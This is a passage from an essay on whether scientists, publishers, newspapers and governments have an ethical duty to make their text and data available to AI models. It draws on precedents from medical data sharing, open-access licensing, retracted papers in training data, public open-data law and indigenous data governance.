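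Neither the library comparison nor the public domain comparison implies that the public may use new work immediately and for free, since libraries generally buy their books and a copyright can last for decades after the author's death. Access to a model also costs more to provide than access to a public domain text, because every answer uses energy and computing power. Crowcroft and colleagues accept these limits and want a right of access that stays within them.

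If a society adopted their claim, however, the argument about free riding would be stronger. Today, a publisher that opens its site has no assurance that its staff or readers will be able to afford the resulting model. If everyone had a secure right to use the model, producers would be contributing to something they had a share in.

### The precedent of medical records

Medicine has dealt with a similar question for longer. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) observes that one person's brain recordings cannot support an AI system, but the combined recordings of tens of thousands of people can support a valuable commercial one. It compares the resulting questions about who should benefit to the anger of writers and journalists at language models. It also notes that bioethicists have discussed these questions for decades in connection with tissue samples and genetic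 data.

In 2013 the bioethicist Ruth Faden and colleagues proposed an ethical framework for a learning healthcare system, one that continually gathers evidence from the care it gives and uses it to improve later care. *Accommodating quality and service improvement research within existing ethical principles* lists the framework's seven obligations. Several protect patients, such as the obligations to respect their rights and to give each of them the best care. The last is to contribute to the common purpose of improving care. According to *What makes public health studies ethical?*, this obligation also applies to individual patients, but only under limited conditions.

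The reasoning resembles the principle of fair play. A patient's treatment depends on what doctors learned from earlier patients, so she should let doctors learn from hers. *Ethical issues raised by artificial intelligence and big data in population health*, a literature review, reports that on this view, refusing to share health data may count as selfishness or free riding.

David Larson and colleagues extended Faden's framework to AI in 2020. On their account, clinical data have served their main purpose once a hospital has used them to treat the patient, and should then benefit future patients. Nobody owns the data in the traditional sense. Whoever holds them is a steward, with a duty to protect patients' privacy and make the data widely available. A hospital may charge for access only to recover its costs. It does not need patients' consent if getting it would be prohibitively expensive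 or burdensome, provided there are strict ethical safeguards. *Lung cancer screening with AI can discover cures for many early diseases* draws on this framework to propose a public utility that would give researchers access to donated lung scans.

Müller (2022), in *Is there a civic duty to support medical AI development*, rejects three arguments for a duty to share health records. One appeals to a duty to rescue, and Müller replies that sharing a record does not itself rescue anyone. Ploug (2020), in *In Defence of informed consent for health record research*, similarly concludes that no version of the duty of easy rescue creates a perfect duty to take part in health record research.

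The next argument is that sharing does much good at little risk. Its defenders cite an estimate that about 0.02% of Americans had their health data breached between 2009 and 2016, while about 0.7% were injured in traffic in 2009 alone. Müller objects that an average does not show who bears the risk or how bad the harm is. The benefits may also go mainly to patients who can afford the new technology.

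The remaining argument, about property, is that public institutions pay to collect and organise health records, so they may use them for the public good, much as a government may spend taxes on projects that some taxpayers dislike. Müller replies that patients help to produce the data too, and that the same reasoning would give a technology company rights over any records it had paid to collect. Ploug has pointed out that a government can refund misspent taxes but that nobody can take back a leaked diagnosis. Patients may also lose trust. When England's health service began care.data, a programme to gather family doctors' records in a central database, it explained the opt-out poorly. Many patients avoided seeking help or kept information from their doctors, and the service paused the programme after a year.

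Müller does allow for a duty under seven conditions. The data must be hard to trace to individuals and well protected, and developers must take no more than they need. The model must be unlikely to endanger people or discriminate against them, and every citizen must have access to it and to the resulting knowledge without legal or economic barriers. Developers must be open about what they do and must not reuse the data for other purposes without consent. Müller thinks very few projects meet these conditions, and proposes that people's responsibilities depend on their positions. In a pandemic, for example, a patient might act responsibly by sharing records with a project that forecasts infections and declining to share them with an unimportant one. Scientists would choose worthwhile projects, companies would obey data protection law, and governments would maintain safeguards.

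### From patients' records to published text

Müller's conditions about privacy matter much less for published text, because anyone can already read the medical publisher's page on aspirin, and it contains no patient's secrets. The conditions about access, openness and reuse still matter as much, and a typical commercial chatbot meets them badly. Its best version often costs money, its developer says little about the training data, and the same model may later serve purposes that no contributor expected. *The Ethics of Leveraging Routinely Collected Patient Data for AI Development* finds a similar worry in the medical literature, that patients could not have anticipated what AI developers would later do with their data. A publisher that put its pages online in 2005 could hardly have anticipated their use in AI training either.

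Larson's argument applies poorly to the medical publisher, because a hospital's records are a by-product of treating patients. The hospital has already earned its income from the treatment, so a ban on selling the records at a profit leaves its main business intact. The publisher earns its income from its pages, which continue to serve their main purpose after the first reader has seen them. If it could recover only the cost of making copies, it would lose the income that pays for checking the pages. The argument applies better where somebody has already paid for the work in full, as a hospital might for a treatment guideline that its staff wrote for their own use.

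The case for a duty is also stronger in one respect for patients in a public health service. They receive care they could hardly do without, from a scheme that citizens fund together and can change by voting. They are therefore much closer to Klosko's Anne than a publisher with a chatbot subscription is.

Giving blood is a weaker comparison. In The Regulatory Review's *A New Paradigm for Fueling AI for the Public Good*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier proposes that people donate personal data, such as exercise records, to vetted universities, nonprofits and startups. Donors could receive cheaper access to the resulting tools, or a small stake in the organisations that make them. Publishers could donate text in the same way, and being able to choose the recipient would address some of their objections to supplying large companies.

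But most people admire blood donors without blaming those who don't give, so if donating data is like donating blood, it is probably good rather than required. Giving blood also does little harm to a healthy donor, because the body replaces it, while a publisher whose readers have moved to a chatbot may never get them back. If the publisher receives a stake in return, the donation starts to look like a sale, which may be fairer to the publisher but makes the comparison with giving blood much weaker.

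### When the argument would succeed

Suppose twenty medical publishers agree to build a model together, with each supplying its checked pages and paying part of the cost. All of them can use the model and vote on its rules, and patients can use it for free. One publisher uses the model every day to check its drafts but quietly withholds its best pages, knowing that the others' contributions are enough to make the model work. That publisher is free riding, and the other nineteen have a right to complain, even if no patient gets a worse answer because of it.

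The argument succeeds here because the publisher sought out the benefit and knew where it came from. The other members made real sacrifices under rules that everyone had a say in, and those rules called for pages specifically. The publisher also gains more from the model than it would give up by contributing its share. If it had never joined but used the model through a free public website, it would probably owe something, but it could give money or expert help instead of text.

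A publisher that subscribes to a company's chatbot has paid the price the company asked. It had no say in how the company trained the model, and the company may already have used twenty years of its pages without asking. If the publisher owes anything further for the benefit, it owes it to the people whose work it relies on, and opening its site to the company's crawler is seldom a good way to repay them.

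## What scientists and publishers owe because of their work

A scientist who has never used a chatbot may still have to share her results, because that is part of her job. Professions often create duties like this. People who enter them accept certain rules, get something in return, such as a salary, grants or public trust, and know that others will rely on them. Scientists, journal publishers and newspapers all have professional duties to spread reliable information. But those duties developed to serve human readers, and it is not obvious that any of them requires giving AI models access.

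### The norm that findings belong to everyone

In 1942 the American sociologist Robert Merton described four norms that scientists feel bound by. One of them, which Merton called "communism" and later writers usually call communalism, is that findings belong to the scientific community. His reason was that every discovery builds on other people's work. Under this norm, scientists may claim recognition for a discovery but may not keep it secret or control who uses it.

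Merton was describing what scientists believed, though not all of them agreed. Ian Mitroff, who interviewed scientists studying the Apollo moon rocks, reported in 1974 that some of them defended secrecy. Still, the norm has a good moral reason behind it, since scientists cannot check or build on a result they cannot see.

This is a strong reason to publish, but a weaker reason to let GPTBot crawl a journal's website. Other scientists can test a published article and object to it in print, but training a model on the article doesn't put it through either kind of scrutiny.

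Merton's norm also covers credit. Recognition is the main reward a scientist gets for giving away a discovery, and she loses it when a chatbot repeats the discovery without naming her. Decker (2025), in *The Open Access – AI Conundrum*, warns of "citation laundering", in which a researcher cites an AI answer and the people who did the original work go uncredited. If the norm obliges scientists to share their findings, it also obliges anyone who uses those findings to credit the source.

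### The argument from public funding

Many people think scientists owe access for a simpler reason.

1. The public paid for the research.
2. The public should be able to use what it has paid for.
3. Many people now use research through AI models.
4. Therefore, scientists and their publishers ought to let models learn from it.

The first premise is true of much research but not all of it. Decker, who teaches at a British business school, wrote that such schools are funded largely by foreign students' fees. She added that if paying for research gave people the right to read it, Chinese parents should have a nearly exclusive right to read British research.

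Governments have largely accepted the second premise for human readers. Since July 2025 the US National Institutes of Health has required the researchers it funds to make their accepted manuscripts free to read on the day of publication. UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder, also requires most articles to carry a Creative Commons CC BY licence, which lets anyone copy and adapt a work, even commercially, if they credit the author. Neither funder requires anyone to deliver articles to AI developers.

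Critics of the argument object that a developer is a company, not the public. One of Decker's readers replied that AI companies have contributed their share as long as they pay as much tax as other companies. Taxpayers pay for roads, and haulage firms may use them for profit, but the government may charge lorries more because they do more damage. By the same reasoning, a publisher should not close publicly funded articles to developers merely because developers make money, but it may limit how fast they crawl or charge them for the servers.

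The argument also covers only what the public has paid for. A grant that pays for a clinical trial does not necessarily pay for the journal's editors, though it sometimes does, because many open-access journals charge authors a fee that a grant can cover. A journal paid this way has a much weaker reason to ask developers for more money.

### From free to read to free to train on

The founders of open access wanted people to be able to reuse articles as well as read them for free. They met in Budapest in December 2001 and explained their definition in the Budapest Open Access Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2002). Under that definition, anyone may read and share open-access articles, have a crawler index them, "pass them as data to software" and put them to any other legal use. The founders wanted copyright only to let authors protect the integrity of their work and receive proper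 credit.

Training a model fits this wording easily. Decker replies that the founders were thinking of people. They had considered text mining but could not foresee large language models. When the European Commission recommended open access in 2012, it hoped to help small companies and independent researchers, not some of the richest companies in the world. Decker grants that the usual licences permit machine learning, but thinks scientists chose them to reach more human readers.

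Alison Mudditt, chief executive of the open-access publisher PLOS, takes the opposite view in *What AI Asks of Open Access* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2026). PLOS was one of the earliest and largest sources of open, peer-reviewed science for AI training, and Mudditt thinks the licences are meant for exactly this use. PLOS always saw openness as a way to speed up science, and she would far rather models learned from reviewed research than from the unvetted rest of the web.

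Mudditt has the better argument about permission. A licence for any lawful use is valuable because nobody has to predict the uses, so an author who grants one cannot fairly complain about a use she didn't expect. She can choose a stricter licence next time. According to Kochetkov (2025), in *Who Owns the Knowledge?*, about 28% of research output is under CC BY, and another 22% is under Creative Commons licences with tighter conditions.

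Decker's complaint about credit is harder to answer. One commenter on Mudditt's article pointed out that CC BY requires attribution when someone republishes the words, not when the work influences an answer. That may settle the legal point, but the founders of open access also wanted authors to be "properly acknowledged and cited". A chatbot can rarely do this when it answers from its parameters, but it can when it retrieves the paper, so retrieval serves the original purpose of open access better than training does. A doctor who finds a trial through a chatbot and follows the link to read it is the sort of reader the founders had in mind.

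Permission to use an article is also different from a duty to supply it. The founders wanted free access to depend on the author's consent, "not just user need or desire". They left out textbooks, novels and news because the people who write these usually hope to be paid. The principles of open access therefore don't support the claim that an unwilling textbook author owes access because chatbot users need her book. Anyone who makes that claim must rely on the duty to prevent harm.

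They do support a complaint against a publisher that discourages uses its authors have allowed. Authors Alliance's *Open?* (2025) criticises Wiley and Elsevier, two of the largest journal publishers, for adding website notices that reserve all rights for text mining and AI training. Such a notice is reasonable for subscription articles, but on a page with a CC BY article it could discourage uses that the author has expressly allowed. A publisher that needs to keep crawlers off its site for technical reasons can still support those uses by offering the CC BY articles as a single download.

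### Retracted papers in training data

A journal can retract an article that it finds seriously wrong or fraudulent, which means declaring that nobody should rely on it. The article usually stays online with a notice attached.

Journals have a stronger duty to correct what they have published than to share it. A journal that doesn't let AI models train on its articles is at most withholding help, but one that has published a false result has helped spread it, and leaving the result unmarked lets the harm continue. The duty to correct applies to subscription journals as much as to open ones.

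Many corrections do not reach the data models learn from. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, searched for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, a public collection of scientific text for training models. About 12,200 were there, although journals had retracted them all before December 2022. Nearly half of the retracted papers in health and biology were there. In a sample of the papers Gracia found, 79% had no mention of the retraction anywhere in the collection.

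These figures warrant some caution because Gracia co-founded a company that makes tools for this kind of measurement, and an AI model did almost all the reading and classifying. A retracted paper can also contain true findings. The retraction notices mentioned errors or unreliable results in 27% of cases, while 11% mentioned plagiarism and 10% duplicate publication, neither of which makes a result false. But the collection plainly contains thousands of papers that journals have told people not to trust.

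Gracia did not show that these papers cause wrong answers. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open-weight models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles and asked whether each had been retracted. He chose high-profile articles so that the models would have had a good chance to learn of the retractions. Without web access, the models described between 82% and 88% of the articles as not retracted. When they recognised a retraction, they usually got the reason partly or completely wrong.

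Web access helps, but less than one might expect. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free AI tools between June and September 2025. They asked each tool five questions about each of 15 retracted articles, ranging from a request for an overview of the topic to a question about why the journal had retracted the article. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight of the articles. Three tools sold specifically for research did not do this for any article. When asked for an overview or for relevant articles, the tools presented between two and eight of the 15 retracted articles without a warning.

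Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, asked chatbots which study had reached a particular conclusion about stem cells. The right answer was always a retracted article, so a good answer would name the article and say that it had been retracted. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its 93 answers on retracted articles and warned the user in fewer than two-thirds of those cases.

Chatbots can also wrongly identify papers as retracted. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test of 21 chatbots on papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with more retractions than anyone else. On average, the chatbots missed more than half of the retracted papers and wrongly flagged almost 18% of those that had not been retracted.

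Developers have since replaced all the models used in these tests, and current ones may do better. The scores matter less than the cause of the errors. Without the withdrawal notice, even a very capable model cannot tell from an abstract that a journal later withdrew the article.

### Marking corrections so that machines can find them

A human reader sees the word "RETRACTED" across the page, but software may miss it, especially if it has only the plain text or a copy from before the retraction. So journals also need to record the retraction in metadata, the structured description of an article that databases exchange.

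In *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), NISO, an American standards body for libraries and publishers, asks journals to make an article's status clear to machines as well as people. This takes little work, since only eight of the 23 metadata items for a retracted publication are essential in every case, according to The Scholarly Kitchen (2024). The ethics committee COPE, whose guidelines many journals follow, wants notices issued as soon as possible, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*.

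Some publishers do not mark retracted articles even for human readers. *Characteristics of retracted articles in ophthalmology* reports that more than 20% of the full texts of retracted articles on publishers' websites had no sign of the retraction. Scientists also post preprints before peer review, and in 2024 *Enabling preprint discovery, evaluation, and analysis with Europe PMC* reported that there was no central, machine-readable record of preprint withdrawals.

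Marking corrections only helps if developers use the marks. Gracia tested whether labels help models identify corrections to European Union laws. When five models were given an original passage and its correction without labels, they picked the correct one 53% of the time, close to chance. When each passage had a date and the correction was labeled, the four larger models picked it at least 99% of the time. The labels were in the prompt, so the test supports marking corrections for retrieval but doesn't show whether labels in training data would work as well.

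Developers can already get most of the information they need. *Retraction and correction of scientific articles due to conflicts of interest* explains that Crossref, a nonprofit that maintains metadata for publishers, acquired the main database of retractions in September 2023 and made it readable by software. A journal that has recorded its retraction there has done its part, and is not to blame if a developer trains a model on the paper without checking the free database.

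### Data and negative results

Scientists can also mislead models by what they leave out. Suppose 20 teams test a drug that does nothing, and each has a 5% chance of finding a benefit by luck. The probability that at least one of them finds a benefit is

1 − 0.95^20

or about 64%. If one lucky team publishes and the others don't bother, every article on the drug reports that it works. A model trained on a complete and accurate copy of the literature will then give the wrong answer, as would a careful doctor who had read it all.

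Unpublished results are not on any website, so no change to a robots.txt file can add them to training data. Medicine already has a duty that would fill this gap. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for research on people, requires researchers to make negative and inconclusive results public as well as positive ones. Researchers owe this regardless of AI, because volunteers took risks in the trial so that others could learn from it, and future patients will suffer if nobody does.

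Sharing data is a similar duty, because it lets other scientists find errors before a false result spreads. PLOS makes it a condition of publication, and more and more funders require it too. There are exceptions, such as records that could identify patients. A scientist who publishes her failed trials and shares her data probably does more for the accuracy of models than one who persuades her journal to let in another AI crawler.

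### What scholarly publishers ask for

Large publishers agree that AI needs reliable content, but conclude that developers should pay for it. They argued this in an August 2026 brief to a Californian court, where book authors are suing Databricks and its subsidiary MosaicML over the use of books to train models. The brief accompanies the Association of American Publishers' *Motion for Leave to File an Amici Curiae Brief* (2026), which two other trade groups joined. One is STM, whose members publish over 60% of English-language journal articles. STM wants developers to use its members' work only with "authorization, compensation, and attribution".

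The publishers make ethical arguments as well as legal ones. They say that licence fees pay authors and finance new books and articles, and that developers who buy licences get well-edited text instead of whatever they find online, much of which may be AI-generated. They also argue that licensing helps small developers, because only the largest companies can assemble huge collections on their own. Roy Kaufman, an executive at the Copyright Clearance Center, which sells collective licences, adds in The Scholarly Kitchen that smaller companies generally pay less for a licence. He says publishers have only started asking for consent and have not made their content disappear.

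All of these people have something to sell, and claiming that AI needs their content puts them in a difficult position. If models are dangerous without it, publishers have a strong moral reason to make sure developers can get it. They cannot consistently call their content essential for safety and also claim a right to refuse every offer. If models do nearly as well without it, as Fan and colleagues found on most tests, publishers have less of a duty to supply it, but it is also worth less to developers. Publishers can resolve this by offering licences at prices that developers can afford, including small developers and public projects.

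Pascal Hetzscholdt, who directs Wiley's AI strategy, gives a more specific reason for licensing. In HighWire's *Responsible AI Isn't Optional*, he argues that a publisher can correct errors and insist on attribution only if it has an agreement with the developer. He also says, without giving a source, that developers have trained major models on at least tens of thousands of retracted papers. Gracia's count for a single collection makes the figure plausible. But publishers put those papers into circulation, and Wiley is in a weak position to complain about them because its subsidiary Hindawi retracted more than 8,000 articles in 2023, according to *Nature*.

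Hetzscholdt's argument works well for retrieval. Wiley runs a gateway through which Claude, Perplexity and other systems can fetch its articles, so a correction can take effect at once. The argument works less well for training, because a licence does not change the parameters of a model already trained on the article. A licence also does not guarantee accuracy. OpenEvidence, a chatbot for doctors, signed agreements with the *New England Journal of Medicine* in February 2025 and the JAMA journals that June. When Labenbacher and colleagues tested it soon afterwards, it wrote good topic overviews but was poor at identifying retracted articles. They could test it on only some of their 15 articles, and those may have come from other publishers.

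### Who did the work

One objection to paying publishers for research articles is that other people produce them. Scientists write the articles unpaid, other scientists review them, usually also unpaid, and taxpayers often fund the salaries of both. In 2002 the founders of open access estimated that journals earned an average of about $4,000 per article, while peer review cost about $400. The figures are old and come from critics of the system, but they suggest that peer review accounts for only a small part of what publishers charge.

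Publishers can answer that they also edit, host and correct the articles. That work justifies some payment, but not leaving authors out of the decision. As Kochetkov explains, once an author has transferred all rights to a publisher, the publisher may license the work for AI training without asking the author. When Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, announced an agreement with Microsoft in 2024, many academics complained that they had heard about it only from the news. One of Decker's readers assumed that his publisher had made such a deal and noted that neither he nor his university had received anything.

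Asking authors is evidently possible. HarperCollins, which also made an agreement with Microsoft in 2024, selected some books and offered their authors $2,500 per title to opt in. Journals have far more authors, but they already email each one several times before publication and could add a question about AI.

The medical publisher with the aspirin page has a much stronger case for charging a licence fee than a journal does. It pays doctors to write and check its pages, so the fee replaces money it has spent on the content. A journal that relies on unpaid work has a good claim to recover its costs, but a weak claim to charge as much as buyers will pay. It could meet some of the objection by spending the fees on finding errors and by charging nothing for non-commercial research. Leading publishers set a precedent in 2017, when they promised to let researchers at subscribing institutions mine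 their journals for non-commercial science at no extra cost.

### Journalism and the cost of reporting

Journalists also describe their work as a service to the public, and their professional codes require them to seek the truth, report it and correct their mistakes. But few can afford to write without pay, as scientists do when they publish in journals. Readers, advertisers and donors pay for most reporting, and a newspaper that loses that income can no longer inform the public.

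A hypothetical small-town news site is the only one that sends a reporter to council meetings. Its 1,000 subscribers each pay $120 a year, and it spends $110,000 of the resulting $120,000. If 84 subscribers cancel because a chatbot tells them what the council decided, the site runs at a loss. If it then stops covering the meetings to save money, the chatbot loses its source too. A duty to inform the public cannot require the site to give its reports away when doing so could end the reporting.

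A licence fee of $10,000 a year would let the site lose another 82 subscribers and still cover its costs. The site could also open its reports to crawlers after a month. By then few people would subscribe to read them, but residents might still ask a chatbot why the council closed the swimming pool. The cost of reporting would not be a good enough reason to refuse even delayed access.

### When a paywall is fair to readers but not to models

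Most people accept that a newspaper may charge its readers, even though some cannot afford to pay. It would be strange if the newspaper then had to give the same articles to an AI developer for free. The developer has more money than any reader, and giving it the articles may lose the newspaper many subscriptions, rather than the one it would lose by giving them to a reader.

Refusing a developer can have a worse effect, however. A reader who meets a paywall knows the article exists and can look for it in a library. A person who asks a chatbot may get an answer drawn from an unreliable site, with no sign that a better report exists. The developer could help by having the chatbot mention that it lacks access to the main local newspaper. The newspaper could also help, at almost no cost, by letting retrieval systems see the headline, a one-sentence summary and the link. People would then at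 least learn that the article exists, and some might subscribe.

An exclusive licence is also harder to defend than an ordinary paywall. When a newspaper charges every reader the same price, anyone who pays can read it. If it sells its only reports on a subject to one developer and agrees to refuse all others, people who use a different chatbot cannot get the information through it at any price. The newspaper can justify this by the cost of reporting only if it needs the exclusive fee to keep its reporters employed.

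The case for letting chatbots retrieve a newspaper's articles is strongest when the newspaper has already made them free. In March 2020 many newspapers dropped their paywalls for articles about the coronavirus, and some do the same during hurricanes and floods, because people may come to harm without the information. A newspaper that still blocks retrieval of these articles protects no subscription income on them, and it may fail to reach someone who has asked a chatbot whether the road out of town is flooded.

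## What governments owe, and what communities may withhold

A newspaper that reports a flooded road has reporters to pay, but taxpayers already fund the agency that closed the road, and it loses nothing if a chatbot passes the news on.

This is why the case for a duty to supply AI models is strongest for governments. Officials use public money to write laws, tax guidance and vaccination schedules, answer to the public for that work, and seldom depend on selling the text for income. Governments, unlike medical publishers, also punish people who get the rules wrong. Someone who asks a chatbot which expenses she can deduct and gets last year's rule may have to pay a penalty to the same office that had the right rule on its website.

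Publishing information on a free website may not fulfil a government's duty to inform the public. Governments have long translated forms and put leaflets in waiting rooms, because text that people never see does not inform them. Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues report in *Improving LLM Access to Federal Open Data* that ChatGPT referred 12 million visits to American federal websites in August 2025. Other users presumably read ChatGPT's answer without visiting the site.

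The case is weaker for public bodies that earn money from data, such as Ordnance Survey, Britain's mapping agency. If it gave all its maps away, Parliament would have to decide who should replace the lost income.

### What governments have promised

American law already imposes much of this duty. According to the congressional auditors at GAO, the OPEN Government Data Act, enacted in January 2019, generally requires federal agencies to publish information as open data by default. The data must be machine-readable, which the act defines as easy for a computer to process without human help or loss of meaning.

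Compliance has been slow. The White House took six years to issue the guidance that agencies needed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *OMB Releases OPEN Government Data Act Guidance* (2025). That guidance, the Office of Management and Budget's *Phase 2 Implementation of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018* (2025), lists innovation in AI among its aims. It was still in effect in February 2025, after the change of president. MeriTalk reported that it set nine tasks, the last due by 30 September 2026.

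The Department of Commerce published *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Open Data* (2025), its advice on preparing public data for AI, a day after the memorandum. The department includes the Census Bureau and the weather service and publishes more than 150,000 datasets. A year later, its acting chief data officer spoke of "a huge amount of uptake", according to FedScoop's *Federal officials tap open-source standard to improve GenAI access to public data*. That is hard to check because the department didn't include a way to measure whether a dataset follows the advice.

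Congress has considered making such preparation compulsory. The U.S. Senate's *S. 4098* (2026), which went to committee in March, would set standards for government data that AI can use. Federal agencies would have to apply them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government to Ready Data for AI Firms in Bipartisan Senate Bill* (2026). AIP's *AI-Ready Federal Data Guidelines Act* (2026) page shows that a House bill from June is specifically about data for training models.

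Since June 2024, European Union rules have required public bodies to release "high-value" datasets, such as maps, weather records and company registers, free of charge and in a form that software can query. The European Commission's *Data Union Strategy* (2025) commits the Commission to proposing that the rules also cover legal, judicial and administrative data, and to making 30 million digitised cultural works available for AI development. Both are due by the end of December 2026. The Commission also admits that member states have applied the existing rules inconsistently.

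The Commission's reasons are mostly economic. It wants European companies to compete with American and Chinese ones, and a policy with that aim could end once the companies no longer need the data. A duty to citizens would continue, since they would still be asking chatbots about the law.

Britain has promised less. Its planned National Data Library is meant to help researchers and companies access public bodies' data. In January 2025 the government accepted a recommendation to identify at least five high-impact public datasets that it would seek to open to AI researchers and innovators. Under this commitment, ministers choose the datasets, and citizens gain no right to any particular one.

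### What "available" requires

Chatbots may be unable to find figures that a government has published. Mendoza and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Gemini for numbers from two public federal datasets. The chatbots correctly answered none of the questions about government spending and 2.1% of those about local health. When models were given the relevant record, they read it correctly nearly every time, so the difficulty lay in finding the data. Many federal sites load their figures with code that runs in the visitor's browser, so crawling them takes more resources, and the instructions for querying a dataset may be spread over several sites.

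The team then used the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic created in 2024, to build servers that let a chatbot send a structured query straight to the database. In tests with the model Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy rose from 18% to 95%. Newer models may cope better with awkward websites. But the failures were dangerous, because a chatbot could link to the health dataset's official page while giving a number that was not in it.

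The Department of Commerce asks its agencies to make many improvements. Most are mundane and inexpensive, and each prevents a particular error.

| What users need | What the department asks for | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| A stable address | A permanent identifier for each dataset and version | The link in an answer leads nowhere |
| A readable format | Simple tables and web pages, not PDF files | Software attaches a number to the wrong row |
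| Dates | The period covered and the date of the last change | An old tax rate passes for the current one |
| Corrections | Version numbers, with notes on what changed | A wrong figure survives beside the right one |
| A licence | Machine-readable terms that mention AI training | A careful developer leaves the data out |
| A way in | A permissive robots.txt file and a means of querying the data | The chatbot turns to an unofficial site |

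Suppose a tax office raises an allowance from $5,000 to $5,500 and posts the change as an undated PDF at a new address, leaving the old page up. A chatbot that finds the old page has no way to detect that the $5,000 figure is out of date. The office has published the correct figure, but not in a way that ensures taxpayers get it.

The department advises developers to have models fetch current statistics and cite them rather than recall any from training. For numbers and rules that change, then, a government's duty is mainly to support retrieval.

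How much an agency owes also depends on its means. A village council with one part-time web editor can date its pages but can hardly run a server for chatbots, so a national government might provide one for many councils to share. Even national agencies have only begun to release such servers. The Census Bureau and the Government Publishing Office, which publishes federal laws, have done so, but FedScoop reported that in early 2026 the government's public collection of these servers listed only the Census Bureau's.

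### Personal records

Public funding alone can't create a duty to supply data. The public also paid to collect census forms, tax returns and many hospital files, and governments shouldn't have to open these, since the people in the records often had no choice about giving the information. The Department of Commerce asks agencies to publish both raw data and the statistics derived from it where possible, but accepts that personal details may rule out publishing the raw data.

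Statistics can expose people as well. Suppose one table reports 12 cases of a disease in a district, and another reports 11 in the same district without its smallest village. Subtracting one from the other shows that one person in the village has the disease, and the neighbours may know who. Neither table reveals this alone, but software that reads thousands of tables will find such pairs more easily than a person would.

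The European Commission plans data labs as a compromise between secrecy and open release. The labs would remove or mask identities and let developers work with sensitive data in a secure setting, on terms the data's holder sets. This suits sensitive records better than publication, because a hospital can end a developer's access to a secure system, but nobody can reliably remove a patient's details from every model trained on them.

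### Official propaganda

Governments also publish falsehoods, sometimes deliberately. A duty to supply reliable information does not cover these, but governments can use the same means to supply propaganda just as well.

The Department of Commerce wants chatbots to rank its data above less authoritative sources. It plans to work with developers on this, and suggests giving them model answers to common questions, with notes on what to avoid. This is sensible for the department's own example, the population of Suitland, Maryland, because the Census Bureau, unlike an estate agent's website, counted the residents. But if a ministry lied about a war, the same arrangement would lead chatbots to rank the lie above other sources.

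Official figures therefore deserve priority only because of how they were produced. A statistical office that publishes its methods, corrects its errors and works independently of ministers has earned some trust on the subjects it measures. A police ministry's account of a death in custody has not earned that trust, even though it also appears on a government site. Developers who give government sites extra weight need to distinguish between the two, and a government that is honest about its statistics has no reason to object.

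### Statistics that disappear

In January 2025, after a presidential order on "gender ideology", American health agencies took down many web pages and datasets, including a long-running survey of teenagers' health. In February a federal judge ordered the agencies to restore many of them. That August the president dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics within hours of a weak jobs report.

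A government that removes accurate statistics because they are embarrassing does damage, rather than merely failing to help. Citizens paid for those statistics, researchers and doctors built work on them, and the officials who remove them hold them in trust for the public. The case is less clear when a private publisher closes a page that was open for twenty years, because it is hard to tell whether the publisher has taken something away or stopped giving it.

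Sometimes an agency has good reason to withdraw data, for instance because a table contains an error or identifies somebody. It can then leave a dated notice at the old address explaining why, as a journal should do with a retracted paper. A chatbot that follows the link can report that the figure was withdrawn, whereas an empty page might lead it to use a worse source.

Copies limit the harm when a government deletes data. In early 2025, Harvard's law library copied more than 311,000 datasets from the US federal government's data catalogue. It could do so freely because federal government works have no copyright in the United States, which is one reason licences matter. But when officials cancel a survey, there are no new results to copy. Ending data collection does more lasting damage to what models can learn than deleting old results, and it attracts less attention because no page disappears.

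### Languages with little text

Retrieval is of limited use if the chatbot writes the user's language badly. Models learn grammar and vocabulary in training, so for small languages a government may owe training data as well.

A government's contribution can also be large. If the web holds 50 million words of good text in a language, a government that publishes 5 million words of laws, schoolbooks and health advice increases that total by a tenth. The same amount would make no visible difference in English. Such contributions matter more where machine-written pages already fill much of a language's Wikipedia. The European Commission plans to ask speakers of smaller European languages to contribute specialised text to a collection of 477 billion tokens.

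Iceland, which has about 400,000 people, approached AI developers directly. Its president led a delegation to American technology companies in 2022, and in March 2023 OpenAI announced that it was improving GPT-4's Icelandic with the help of Miðeind, an Icelandic language technology company. About 40 volunteers gave the model prompts, chose its best answers and corrected them. Icelanders feared that young people would switch to English if their phones and computers could not handle Icelandic.

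In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster that belongs to Māori tribes in the far north of New Zealand, asked the public to read Māori phrases aloud. Within ten days it had collected about 300 hours of speech with matching text. An American company offered to buy recordings by the hour, but Te Hiku refused and used them to build its own speech recognition system. It shares its data only under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, which requires that the use benefit Māori. Its leaders pointed out that schools had once beaten Māori children for speaking the language, and that companies would now be selling it back to their descendants.

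The refusal did not keep the Māori language out of commercial models. OpenAI trained its speech recognition model Whisper, released in 2022, on more than 1,300 hours of audio labelled as Māori, several times as much as Te Hiku had gathered in those ten days.

Iceland and Te Hiku both wanted their languages to work on modern devices, but they differed over whom they could trust to do it. Iceland is a state with its own laws, universities and elected leaders, and it offered lessons in grammar. Te Hiku was guarding recordings that people had made of their voices for their own community, in a country where the authorities had tried to suppress the language. It also had the skill to build the tools itself. A community without engineers might face a harsher choice between a company's product and no product at all.

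### The CARE principles

Advocates of open data usually cite the FAIR principles, which American federal data standards follow. Under these principles, data should be findable, accessible, interoperable (able to work with other data) and reusable. The principles cover how easily people can share and use data, but not who should benefit from the data or decide where they go. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of indigenous researchers and advocates, published the CARE principles to address those questions.

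CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. For Te Hiku's recordings, collective benefit means Māori should gain from what others build with them. Authority to control means Māori institutions decide who may use them. Responsibility means anyone who uses them must show how the work supports Māori, for example by training Māori engineers. Ethics means putting people's rights and wellbeing first at every stage, including in uses nobody foresaw when the recordings were made.

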